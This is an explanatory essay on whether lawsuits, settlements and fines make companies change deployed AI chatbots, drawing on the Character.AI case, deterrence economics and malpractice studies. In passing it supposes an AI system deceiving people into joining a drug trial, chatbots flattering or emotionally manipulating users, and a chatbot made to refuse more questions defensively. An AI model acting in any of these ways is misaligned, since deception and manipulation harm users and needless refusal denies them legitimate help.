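# Do liability payouts change how deployed AI systems behave, or only put a price on harm?

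## What counts as a payout, and what counts as a change in behavior

Liability is legal responsibility for causing harm or breaking a rule, and companies mostly meet it by paying money. A payout is a settlement, a damages judgment or a fine that a company pays. Many people hope that payouts over artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do more than compensate for harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, argues that the prospect of adverse judgments or costly settlements can push AI companies toward safer practices. But a company can also pay, treat the sum as a cost of doing business and leave the product unchanged.

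A lawsuit from Florida shows how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion-chatbot app Character.AI, together with its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and on 15 October 2026 Garcia dismissed the case for good. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reconstructs this sequence from the docket, which does not include the settlement terms. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. Presumably the family received money. The court file does not show whether the app changed after the settlement, or whether any payment contributed to a change.

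### The legal instruments

In the United States, such a dispute can end in several ways, which differ in where the money goes, what outsiders can read, and whether the company owes anything besides money.

| Instrument | What it is | Who gets the money | Are the terms public? | Anything besides money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages judgment | A court's order to pay for harm, after the plaintiff wins | The injured person | Yes | Only if the judge adds an injunction |
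| Private settlement | A contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim | The plaintiff | Often not | Whatever the parties agree |
| Civil fine, or civil penalty | A non-criminal penalty for breaking a law, rule or order | The government | As a rule | Only through a separate order |
| Injunction | A court's order to do something or to stop doing it | Nobody | As a rule | Yes, and only that |
| Consent judgment | A settlement that a judge enters as a court order | Victims, the government or both | As a rule | Yes |
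| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file criminal charges but drop them later if the company meets set terms | Victims and the government | Normally | Yes |
| Non-prosecution agreement | A similar bargain, in which prosecutors file no charges | Victims and the government | Normally | Yes |

The vast majority of injury claims end in private settlements before judgment, according to Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, and a claim that reaches judgment can take years or even decades. In the recent suits over social media and young people, for example, Snap and TikTok settled before a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google on similar claims (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, *Designing Technology Remedies*, 2026). Neither deal's details were public (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). Snap later settled with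 two more plaintiffs during jury selection, which cut short the next trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

A private settlement may well include a promise to change the product, but normally only the people who signed it can enforce that promise, and if they keep the settlement secret, nobody else can check whether the promise exists. The judge does not have to examine the settlement either. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit after learning of the deal and gave the parties 90 days to finalize it or reopen the case. Garcia's final notice mentions "required court approvals", but even these did not put the terms on the docket.

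A consent judgment, also called a consent decree, is easier to enforce than an ordinary settlement agreement. If the other side breaches a decree, the Department of Justice can ask the judge to hold it in contempt, whereas enforcing a settlement agreement requires a new suit for breach of contract, according to the department's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023). That guidance concerns suits against governments. Companies also enter consent decrees, agreeing to specific actions without admitting fault while the court keeps jurisdiction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consent Decree*.

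The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can settle cases administratively. The company signs a consent agreement, again without admitting liability, and the agency normally invites public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Each later violation of the order can then bring a civil penalty (FTC, 2025). The penalty is for breaching the order rather than for the original harm, so it is a sanction for something forbidden, whereas damages can work more like a price for something permitted. State governments can also win money in jury trials. Chapman and colleagues note that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children.

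Companies can settle criminal cases through deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, which the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* places between dropping a case and convicting the company. *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 152 of these agreements. Their terms included restitution to victims, forfeiture of the proceeds, penalties and better compliance programs. Some also required the company to hire, at its own expense, an outside compliance monitor to check and report on whether it kept the terms. Prosecutors typically filed only the deferred prosecution agreements in court, but current department policy is to publish both kinds online except in exceptional circumstances.

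A remediation condition is a term that requires a stated change to a product or process. Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 past remedies and concluded that money without such conditions is unlikely to prevent future harm, especially where a company can easily absorb the payment. They drew on legal practice and interviews, and did not measure harm before and after the remedies. One of the three organizations behind the review, Tech Justice Law, also represents plaintiffs in chatbot suits.

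### The layers of a deployed system

The deployed system, which users think of as "the chatbot", has several parts. The model's weights are the large set of numbers that the developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model continues any given text. The instructions are standing text that the company places before each conversation to set the chatbot's character and limits. Filters are separate programs that scan what the user types and what the model produces, and block or replace some of it. The interface includes the default settings, on-screen reminders and controls for what the chatbot remembers from earlier sessions. Age and access rules determine who can use the chatbot and for how long. The company then monitors use through logs, user reports and staff who read worrying conversations.

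A remedy can require a change to any one of these. Chapman and colleagues trace sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree, partly to training decisions, so an order against it might force a company to retrain the model. New instructions or a filter might be enough to stop replies that play on a user's emotions to prolong a conversation. The same team wants minors to get a version without human-mimicking features by default. It also suggests limits on how chatbots store and use "memories", and recommends age checks and regular measurement of the harm in question. Settlements outside AI have required product changes about as specific as these. Epic Games, a video-game company, had to turn off voice and text chat for children by default, and Thomson Reuters agreed to cap the number of results from its person-search tool.

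The layer a company changes matters in practice. A company can rewrite instructions in an afternoon and restore the old ones just as fast. Retraining costs far more, but it affects every product that uses the new weights, while a filter in one app doesn't affect other apps that run on the same model. A company that puts a newer model behind an old filter has also changed the deployed system, even though the filter is the same.

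The law may push companies toward changing the outer layers. When Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward in May 2025, she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Moen reports that she cited the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools as examples. If other judges draw the same line, plaintiffs will find it easier to sue over a missing age check than over what the model writes, and companies will have the most reason to fix the age check. That is a guess from one early ruling, and the case settled before a higher court could review it.

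### A scale of responses

After a company or its insurer pays, the company may leave the deployed system as it is. A slightly stronger response is to add a warning or rewrite the terms of service to say that minors may not use the app. The company may go further and restrict access, by shutting out an age group or limiting what that group can do. An engineering fix changes the system itself, for example by retraining the model or adding a filter that catches talk of suicide. The most drastic response is to withdraw the product.

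Engineering remediation is a change to the deployed system that makes the harmful behavior rarer or less damaging, and this definition works as a test for most of this scale. Payment alone does not meet it. Neither do new contract terms, which move legal risk from the company to the user but don't change the chatbot's replies. Warnings are harder to classify because they are part of the interface and could change what people do, but the record gives little reason to presume that they do. Chapman and colleagues leave remedies that depend on user consent out of their recommendations because people who see frequent prompts stop making real decisions about them. They also describe low uptake of the safety tools that platforms offer. A warning should count as remediation only when somebody has shown that it reduced the harm.

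Restricting access counts as a change in behavior because access rules are part of the deployed system, and a child who can't use the chatbot can't be harmed by talking to it. But the protection depends on how well the age check works, and everyone who still has access uses the same chatbot as before. An engineering fix is the clearest case, provided the harmful behavior decreases and stays lower. Checking this requires behavior-change verification, which means testing the deployed system after the remedy.

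Changes inside a company are easy to mistake for changes in its product. FTC consent decrees routinely require staff training, yet Chapman and colleagues found no evidence that training structurally improves design. When the GAO asked how the Justice Department knew whether its agreements with companies worked, the department had no measures. The GAO proposed two: whether the company repeats the crime, and whether it carries out the agreement's terms. It offered the second as a stand-in for reform, but it would be a weak measure of whether an AI product had changed, since a company can appoint every officer and file every report a settlement requires and still ship a chatbot with the same fault.

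Withdrawal is hard to classify. It ends the harm from that product, which no filter can guarantee, but it produces no safer chatbot and takes away whatever good the old one did. Users may move to a competitor. Withdrawal can also harm users directly. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, lawyers for families suing the company worried about young users who had come to depend on the chatbots and would lose them suddenly, as Nolan reports. A company's financial trouble can also lead to a product being withdrawn or sold without anyone deciding whether it is safe. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Withdrawal is plainly a response to liability in some cases, but it is best to count it separately from engineering remediation, because the two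 have different drawbacks and other companies learn different things from them.

### The company that pays and the companies that watch

Specific deterrence is the effect of a payout on the later conduct of the company that paid. General deterrence is the effect on other companies, which may change their conduct merely because they could face a payout too. The Department of Justice claims that corporate prosecutions have both effects. It expects a prosecution to change the culture of the prosecuted company, and it considers other corporations "likely to take immediate remedial steps" when prosecutors charge one company with misconduct that is widespread in its industry. This comes from a manual for prosecutors, so it is better evidence of the department's hopes than of companies' behavior.

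How a case ends matters a good deal for general deterrence. If the FTC wins a contested administrative case over an unfair or deceptive practice, it can then seek civil penalties from companies outside the case that engaged in the practice while actually knowing it was unlawful. According to the FTC memo, this power requires a litigated decision, so a settlement does not create it. Rivals learn even less from a secret settlement, because they cannot work out what the harm cost if they know only that the case is over. They can still see new lawsuits, however. One day after Garcia's case closed, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

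### Why the cause of a change is hard to establish

Even when a product clearly changes, the payout is only one possible reason. Character.AI announced its limits on under-18s in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and more than two months before the parties told the court of a settlement. The payment therefore cannot have caused the change, but the expectation of having to pay might have. The deaths, the press coverage, or the FTC's investigation at the time into how chatbots affect children might also have contributed. The company said it was putting teen safety first.

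Timing helps somewhat to tell these causes apart. A fix within days of a death, before anyone has sued, suggests that the harm or the headlines prompted it. A fix that follows the filing of a suit may owe more to the suit than to any eventual payout, since legal costs and exposure begin at once; van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of long litigation can strongly influence what companies do. If every company makes the same change in the month a new law takes effect, the law is the likely reason. Causes are harder to identify with AI products because developers constantly replace models and rewrite instructions for commercial reasons, so a harmful behavior may fade or return with an update that had nothing to do with safety.

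Comparing a company that paid with similar companies that nobody sued can understate the effect of a payout. Both face the same news and the same laws, which makes the comparison a natural one, but the other companies may also improve because they fear being sued next, an effect called general deterrence. If they do, the gap between the two groups shrinks, and a researcher will conclude that the payout did little when it actually changed behavior in both. Internal documents could show why a team made a change, but a settlement before trial often keeps them private.

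It is easiest to show what caused a change when a remediation condition names that change. A settlement between Meta and a group of states contains binding requirements to protect young users on Facebook and Instagram, so unless Meta had already planned those protections, there is little doubt that the settlement caused them. Whether they will reduce the harm is a separate question, and according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design*, the important decisions about how to implement and evaluate them are still to come.

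## Why paying for harm should make products safer, and where the argument can fail

People who expect payouts to change products are relying, often without spelling it out, on an argument from economics. It has four premises:

1. The company pays for the harm that its product causes.
2. The company can foresee roughly what it will pay.
3. The company can make the product less harmful.
4. The people who decide on the design feel the cost.

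If all of these conditions hold, the company will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because that is the cheapest course, even if nobody there cares about the victims. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies this argument to AI. Developers create risks that fall on other people, which economists call a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk bear its cost. For carbon emissions, a tax does this better than lawsuits, because a government can measure each ton but can hardly trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks lawsuits are better suited to AI, because a regulator would struggle to say how much risk one company's decisions add, whereas a court can often trace an injury to a product and its maker.

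### The Hand formula and a worked example

The best-known legal version of this reasoning comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the reduction in the probability of an accident (p) multiplied by the loss (L). A party is negligent if it skips a precaution when B is less than pL. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless in this sense, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

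Suppose an AI company could add a safeguard to its chatbot for $80 million a year, and the safeguard would prevent 20 injuries a year that each do $10 million of harm. The safeguard is worth building because it would prevent $200 million of harm a year. With 10 million users, it costs $8 per user and removes a two-in-a-million risk of a $10 million injury, which is worth $20 per user.

The company stands to lose its expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. If every victim collects in full, leaving out the safeguard costs the company $200 million a year, so it builds the safeguard. If only one injury in ten leads to payment, the company expects to pay for two injuries, or $20 million. It then saves $60 million a year by paying those victims instead of spending $80 million on the safeguard. The other victims bear $180 million of harm themselves.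 The company would break even on the safeguard if eight of the 20 victims collected.

A court could restore the incentive by awarding ten times the harm. Two victims would then collect $100 million each, the company's expected liability would return to $200 million, and it would build the safeguard. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, calls this the rule of the reciprocal, because the multiplier is one divided by the probability of paying. A smaller multiplier would also work, since any award above $40 million per successful claim makes the safeguard cheaper than the expected liability. Cooter recommends that courts normally impose the minimum punishment that deters. But to find that minimum, a court has to know what the safeguard costs, which the company knows far better than the judge.

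A figure such as $10 million per injury is hard to set because no sum of money makes a parent indifferent to a child's death. Cooter's solution is to calculate damages from the precautions a community already expects. If people think an actor should spend $100 to cut the risk of a child's death by 0.0001, damages of $1 million will make a self-interested actor spend it. The same calculation gives $4 million per injury for the chatbot company, if the community expects it to build the safeguard and every victim collects.

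### Claims that nobody brings

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a shortfall. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) describes several that affect people who rely on AI for legal advice. Many providers put broad liability waivers in their terms of service. Even if the waiver doesn't block a claim, the user must prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, which takes technical experts and costly access to the company's records. Many of these users turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

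Small losses are especially unlikely to lead to a claim. Amir and colleagues give the example of an airline passenger who has lost $50 on a canceled flight and would have to pay a lawyer $500 to recover it. With a $10 AI adviser, the passenger might well sue, so AI could also narrow the shortfall in claims. Amir and colleagues argue from the structure of the market rather than from counts of claims, so they don't establish how large the problem is.

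Some victims never learn that anyone wronged them. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies come to light. Fraud is not the same as a faulty chatbot, but the worked example shows what a similar rate would mean. If a third of the victims collected, the company would expect to pay about $67 million, so it would still leave out the $80 million safeguard.

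Secret settlements could further weaken the incentive to make products safer. Someone whose relative came to harm after using a chatbot may not connect the two until they read about a similar case, and lawyers are more willing to take a claim when earlier plaintiffs have already found the evidence. A company may pay its first plaintiffs extra for their silence, which raises its costs a little but could prevent many later claims. The number is hard to estimate because nobody records the claims that secrecy prevents.

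That also makes the right multiplier hard to calculate, because a judge has to guess how many victims didn't sue. Cooter thinks there should be no multiplier when everyone is bound to hear of the harm, and gives the grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* as an example. US law is another obstacle. Weil explains that courts traditionally reserve punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them reach a high multiple of the harm.

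### Companies that can't pay

A company may escape payment because nobody makes it pay (the "disappearing defendant" problem) or because it doesn't have the money (the "judgment proof" problem). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that other scholars had used the two terms as synonyms, and propose to separate them. The difference matters for remedies because a damages multiplier, which raises awards to make up for claims that are never brought, doesn't help when the company can't pay.

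Suppose the chatbot company has only $60 million in assets. Even if every victim sued and won, the company could lose no more than that, so its owners won't spend $80 million to build the safeguard. The tenfold multiplier doesn't help either. If each of the 20 victims has an independent one-in-ten chance of winning, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them wins and takes everything the company has. The expected loss is then about $53 million, and a hundredfold multiplier wouldn't increase it.

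*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the general case of an injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) expresses the problem mathematically. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of harm at that level of care, *h* the size of the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society is best off when the injurer minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer instead minimizes *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, where *min(y, h)* is the smaller of its assets and the harm. An injurer whose assets are less than the harm therefore takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

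Such injurers also take on activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Amir and colleagues say AI start-ups are in a similar position because a small company can serve thousands of users cheaply and make the same error with each of them. Better-known companies can fail too. CBS News reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

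A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise bear. To address this, governments can make insurance compulsory. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the activity's expected harm of $10,000.

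Whether insurance also makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful they are. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the premium by $500, whereas the uninsured person would gain only $100 from the same effort. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the person does, so insurance weakens the incentive to take care. In that case, Shavell thinks it may be better to require a minimum level of assets, though this shuts out some people whose activity would do more good than harm.

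If the law made the $60 million company carry $200 million of cover, and every victim claimed, the insurer would charge $200 million more without the safeguard than with it. The company would have to build the safeguard or shut down. This too works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. Shavell observed that insurers can verify a physical safety device more easily than they can judge how well a utility trains its operators. A chatbot filter resembles both, because an insurer can easily confirm that it exists but would find it harder to know how often it fails. An insurer that tested the filter would be acting almost as a private regulator. Insurance also can't make up for missing claims. If only one victim in ten collects, the insurer's discount for the safeguard is $20 million, and the company again has too little financial reason to build it.

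Weil wants required insurance coverage to increase with a system's dangerous capabilities. For disasters too large to insure, where a court could never collect damages afterward, he proposes that courts charge companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if disaster comes without smaller accidents first. It also depends on the defendant having $2 billion, and would not make a company with $60 million any more careful.

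### Risks that companies misjudge or can't reduce

A company can't weigh a cost it doesn't foresee. In Cooter's example, an employer who wrongly believes that asbestos dust poses only a small risk of lung cancer will take too few precautions despite being liable, because the employer multiplies the damages by too low a probability. Juries also make damages hard to predict. Cooter reports that recent punitive awards had ranged from a tenth of the compensatory damages to 410,000 times as much, and he blames the lack of clear instructions on how to calculate them. An executive who faces that range may reasonably ignore it or panic.

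But liability also gives companies a reason to find out about risks, just as it gives the soft-drink bottler in Cooter's example a reason to inspect its bottles. Weil adds that an insurer tends to be more cautious than an optimistic founder. He also wants legislators to settle the liability rules in advance, because companies respond to what they expect to pay, and they can't form that expectation while the rules are unclear.

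The company must also be able to prevent or reduce the harm. Weil says that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He argues that this favors strict liability, which would reward companies for finding new precautions, whereas a negligence rule would require only well-established ones.

Even when no precaution would prevent the harm, a payout can affect whether the company offers the product at all. Suppose the chatbot earns $150 million a year before safety and liability costs, and causes 30 injuries a year without the safeguard and 10 with it. The safeguard costs $80 million a year and the remaining injuries do $100 million of harm, so even with the safeguard, the total cost is more than the chatbot earns. Under strict liability, the company will withdraw the chatbot if every victim collects. Under negligence, it builds the safeguard, owes nothing for the remaining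 injuries and keeps $70 million.

### Managers, shareholders and the delay before the bill

Delay alone can defeat the incentive to make a product safer. Suppose that all 20 victims collect in full, but only after ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the $200 million bill is worth about $77 million today, less than the cost of the safeguard. Courts can correct for this by adding interest to the award. But the people inside a company who choose a risky design may gain from it without bearing the liability later. An executive who expects to leave in three years, for example, may not care about the bill.

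Admati and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when shareholders want misconduct to continue. In the model, a manager divides limited resources between a beneficial activity and a harmful one. The government sets fines for the harmful activity, and the company then writes the manager a pay contract that maximizes profit after fines. Because the company can rewrite the contract when the fines change, it can undo much, and sometimes all, of a fine's effect on the manager's conduct.

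When one victim in ten collects, the chatbot company adds $60 million to its annual profit by leaving out the safeguard. An executive who receives 1 percent of profits gains $600,000 from leaving it out. If the executive were certain to pay a personal fine of $1 million for doing so, the executive would do better to include the safeguard. But the shareholders still want the extra $60 million. They can raise the executive's share to 2 percent, so that the executive gains $1.2 million by leaving out the safeguard, and cut the executive's salary to offset the larger share. Or the company can cover the fine, which Admati and colleagues describe as common practice.

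They also find that reducing fines for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can increase total harm. Lower fines make misconduct more profitable while it lasts, so companies may do more of it before they report it.

These results depend on Admati and colleagues' stated assumption that fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable. If the chatbot company expected to pay the full $200 million, its shareholders would want the safeguard and write a contract that rewarded the executive for building it. Admati and colleagues also cite earlier research on tax evasion, in which fines on managers generally deterred more than fines on companies, even though companies could partly offset the managers' fines through pay. So personal fines may still be worth having, but regulators shouldn't expect them to deter as much as their face value suggests.

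Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, doubts that shareholders put much pressure on managers. Institutions such as index funds and pension funds hold more than 70 percent of the stock in large US companies, and one of the biggest asset managers owns 10,000 stocks, so a fine on any one company barely affects such an investor. Coffee reports that even record fines seldom move a company's share price, and concludes that companies can easily absorb them. That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because investors may have expected the fine and sold the shares down months earlier. Coffee also notes that the damage to a company's reputation often exceeds the fine. He thinks senior managers could do the most to prevent misconduct but are deterred least by current penalties, and he would cut the whole senior team's incentive pay when a company is convicted.

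### Why paying and carrying on can be the right result

The economic argument sometimes recommends that a company pay for harm and leave its product unchanged. If the safeguard cost $250 million instead of $80 million, it would cost $50 million more than the $200 million of harm it prevents. By this argument, the company should then pay its victims the full $200 million and not build the safeguard.

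Lawyers tend to find this conclusion odd because they think of law as a set of commands. Cooter tried to reconcile the two views in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a digest of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, Cooter's distinction between a price for something permitted and a sanction for something forbidden appears throughout accident law. Strict liability works like a price, because the injurer may go ahead as long as it pays for the harm. Negligence works like a sanction, because the court first decides how careful the injurer should have been.

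People respond differently to prices and sanctions. With a price, a little more harm costs a little more money, so conduct adjusts gradually as the price changes. If the chatbot company's expected payment rises from $70 million to $90 million, it builds the safeguard instead of paying for the harm. With a sanction, costs jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. If the penalty for leaving out a required safeguard falls from $500 million to $400 million, the company's behavior doesn't change, because the smaller penalty is still more than enough to make it comply. Moving the line by requiring a second safeguard would change what the company builds.

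This jump can make up for missing claims. Suppose a third of victims collect in the version where the chatbot causes 30 injuries without the safeguard and 10 with it. Under strict liability, building the safeguard saves the company $67 million in payments, which is less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it builds the safeguard, so it saves the full $100 million it would otherwise pay, and it builds. Cooter concludes that a court needs no damages multiplier where the jump is large. For a similar reason, Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. But a plaintiff normally has to show that the missing safeguard caused the injury. If courts could perfectly separate the 20 preventable injuries from the other 10, the company would owe nothing for those 10 whether or not it built the safeguard, and the jump would disappear.

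The digest also gives Cooter's rule for choosing between a price and a sanction. Officials should set a price if they can measure the harm but don't know how much care is right, and impose a sanction if they know how much care is right but can't measure the harm in each case. Officials might struggle to value the harm a chatbot does to a distressed teenager, but they may well agree that it should respond to talk of suicide by pointing the user to help, which favors a sanction. A price is probably better for a harm like a wrong answer about a flight refund, where officials can measure the loss but don't know how much care is right.

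Some harms should be prohibited rather than priced. A price works best when the payment leaves the victim no worse off, which is possible when a car is wrecked but not when a child dies. Cooter argued in a 1999 paper that when compensation can't do this, efficiency itself may require prohibiting the harm, with penalties that exceed the injurer's gain, whatever the size of the victim's loss.

An observer therefore can't learn much from the fact that a company paid and changed nothing. The company could have paid the full cost of a harm that was too expensive to prevent, a tenth of the cost of a harm it should have prevented, or a penalty for something that nobody meant to permit.

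### The day-care experiment

A penalty that is too small might increase the behavior it is meant to deter. The usual evidence for this is a field experiment reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which ran in ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. After counting late pickups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centers and left the other four as a comparison. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, the centers dropped the fine without explanation.

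Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for each center give these averages:

| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. The first is that parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, because the contract had never said what would happen to latecomers. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. The second explanation needs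 an extra assumption, in their words "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to account for the lateness after the fine ended.

The experiment and the fine were both small. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so 10 shekels was a fair price for half an hour or more of care. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. Later survey experiments that asked people to imagine the same situation found that fines reduced lateness, so the original result does not hold generally.

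The effect should also be weaker in companies than among parents. A large company already treats many legal risks as costs and has lawyers and accountants to estimate them, so a fine may have less guilt to displace. But an engineer who would have fought to fix a dangerous feature may still give up once the company has budgeted for settling claims about it. That is speculation, because the parents in Haifa were spending their own money and answering to a teacher they knew.

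The explanation based on information applies better to AI companies. They don't yet know what courts will make them pay, much as the parents didn't know what the center might do, and they could conclude from a run of cheap settlements that they can afford the worst outcome. But the parents faced one owner who charged a fixed fine. An AI company that settles cheaply with one family can't count on doing the same with the next, whose lawyers may take the case to a jury.

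## What studies of medicine, workplaces and pollution show about liability and fines

If the economic argument is right, people take more care when harm costs them more. To test this, researchers need to compare people whose legal costs for harm changed with similar people whose costs did not. AI products are too new to allow many such comparisons, but hospitals, workplaces and paper mills have allowed them for decades. The results differ widely between settings.

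### Malpractice liability and the quality of care

Medicine has a lot of evidence because US states have repeatedly changed how much injured patients can recover in damages. Researchers most often study caps on noneconomic damages, the money a court awards for things like pain and suffering. If the threat of paying makes doctors careful, injuries should rise in states that introduce a cap, compared with states that don't.

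Most studies of medical malpractice have found no evidence that greater liability improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared care where doctors faced more or less legal risk. Some measured that risk by whether a state had limited lawsuits, and others by the number of claims, the size of payments or the price of malpractice insurance. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no evidence that greater liability reduced deaths. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a benefit. Of 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no effect and seven found an effect in some of their tests.

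A study counted among those seven may have very few significant results. Dhankhar and Khan ran 56 tests on birth outcomes. According to Mello and colleagues, 53 showed no significant effect, two suggested that liability helped and one suggested that it did harm. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 56 tests, so this study is hardly evidence of deterrence. One of the strongest positive results is also hard to take at face value. Lakdawalla and Seabury estimated that when a county's malpractice awards per resident doubled, deaths from all causes fell by 2 percent. Mello and colleagues call this surprisingly large, because medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

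The review has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured legal risk by claims, payouts or premiums, all of which go up when doctors are careless. If bad care attracts lawsuits and lawsuits also improve care, the two effects partly cancel out in the data. Studies of changes in the law avoid this problem, but doctors often don't know their state's law, and researchers can't learn much about how doctors respond to liability from a cap that few doctors have heard of.

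Almost all of these studies also compare more liability with less, rather than with none. The exception is a study by Frakes and Gruber of US military doctors. Active-duty patients cannot sue these doctors for malpractice, but the doctors' other patients can. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, report that patients who couldn't sue received fewer diagnostic procedures and less costly hospital care. Yet Frakes and Gruber found no increase in deaths, readmissions or birth injuries among them. Liability evidently led the doctors to provide additional tests and treatment that did not make patients measurably safer, which is usually called defensive medicine. The patients who couldn't sue may also have benefited from careful habits that the doctors had formed with patients who could, in which case the study would understate the effect of liability.

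An AI company could respond to lawsuits in a similarly defensive way, by having its chatbot refuse more questions or add more disclaimers without making the answers it still gives any safer.

### Why the studies of damages caps disagree

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached a different conclusion from most earlier researchers. They compared five states that introduced damage caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with states that did not. They measured harm with official Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital records to count mishaps such as accidental cuts during surgery and wounds that reopen afterward. Engstrom (2015), reviewing an early version in the online journal Jotwell, reported that a broad range of these avoidable injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps, compared with 26 control states.

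Much of the disagreement with earlier studies comes from what each team counted. Many earlier researchers counted deaths, and Zabinski and Black also found little effect on deaths. They write that the additional mistakes are "usually not serious enough to result in death." In the version of their study that Mello and colleagues reviewed, 62 of 93 tests on non-fatal injuries outside childbirth pointed toward deterrence, whereas 14 of 18 tests on fatal injuries showed no effect. Timing may also matter, because Zabinski and Black found that care got worse gradually after a cap, and a study of only the first year or two could easily miss the change.

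Their result could still be wrong. Only five states changed their laws, all within about two years, so some other change in those states' hospitals could be responsible. Mello and colleagues also suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits may admit more patients with mild conditions. If they stop doing so after a cap, the remaining patients are sicker on average and suffer more complications, even if the care is just as good. But Mello and colleagues found no obvious flaw in the study apart from its narrow focus on one kind of cap.

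In a more recent review of more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages do not generally lead to worse outcomes for patients. They still count Zabinski and Black's study among the exceptions. They also warn that a finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too imprecise to detect one. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from caps, paid for the review. The most reasonable reading is that malpractice liability prevents some non-fatal injuries at most, and that nobody has shown convincingly that it prevents deaths.

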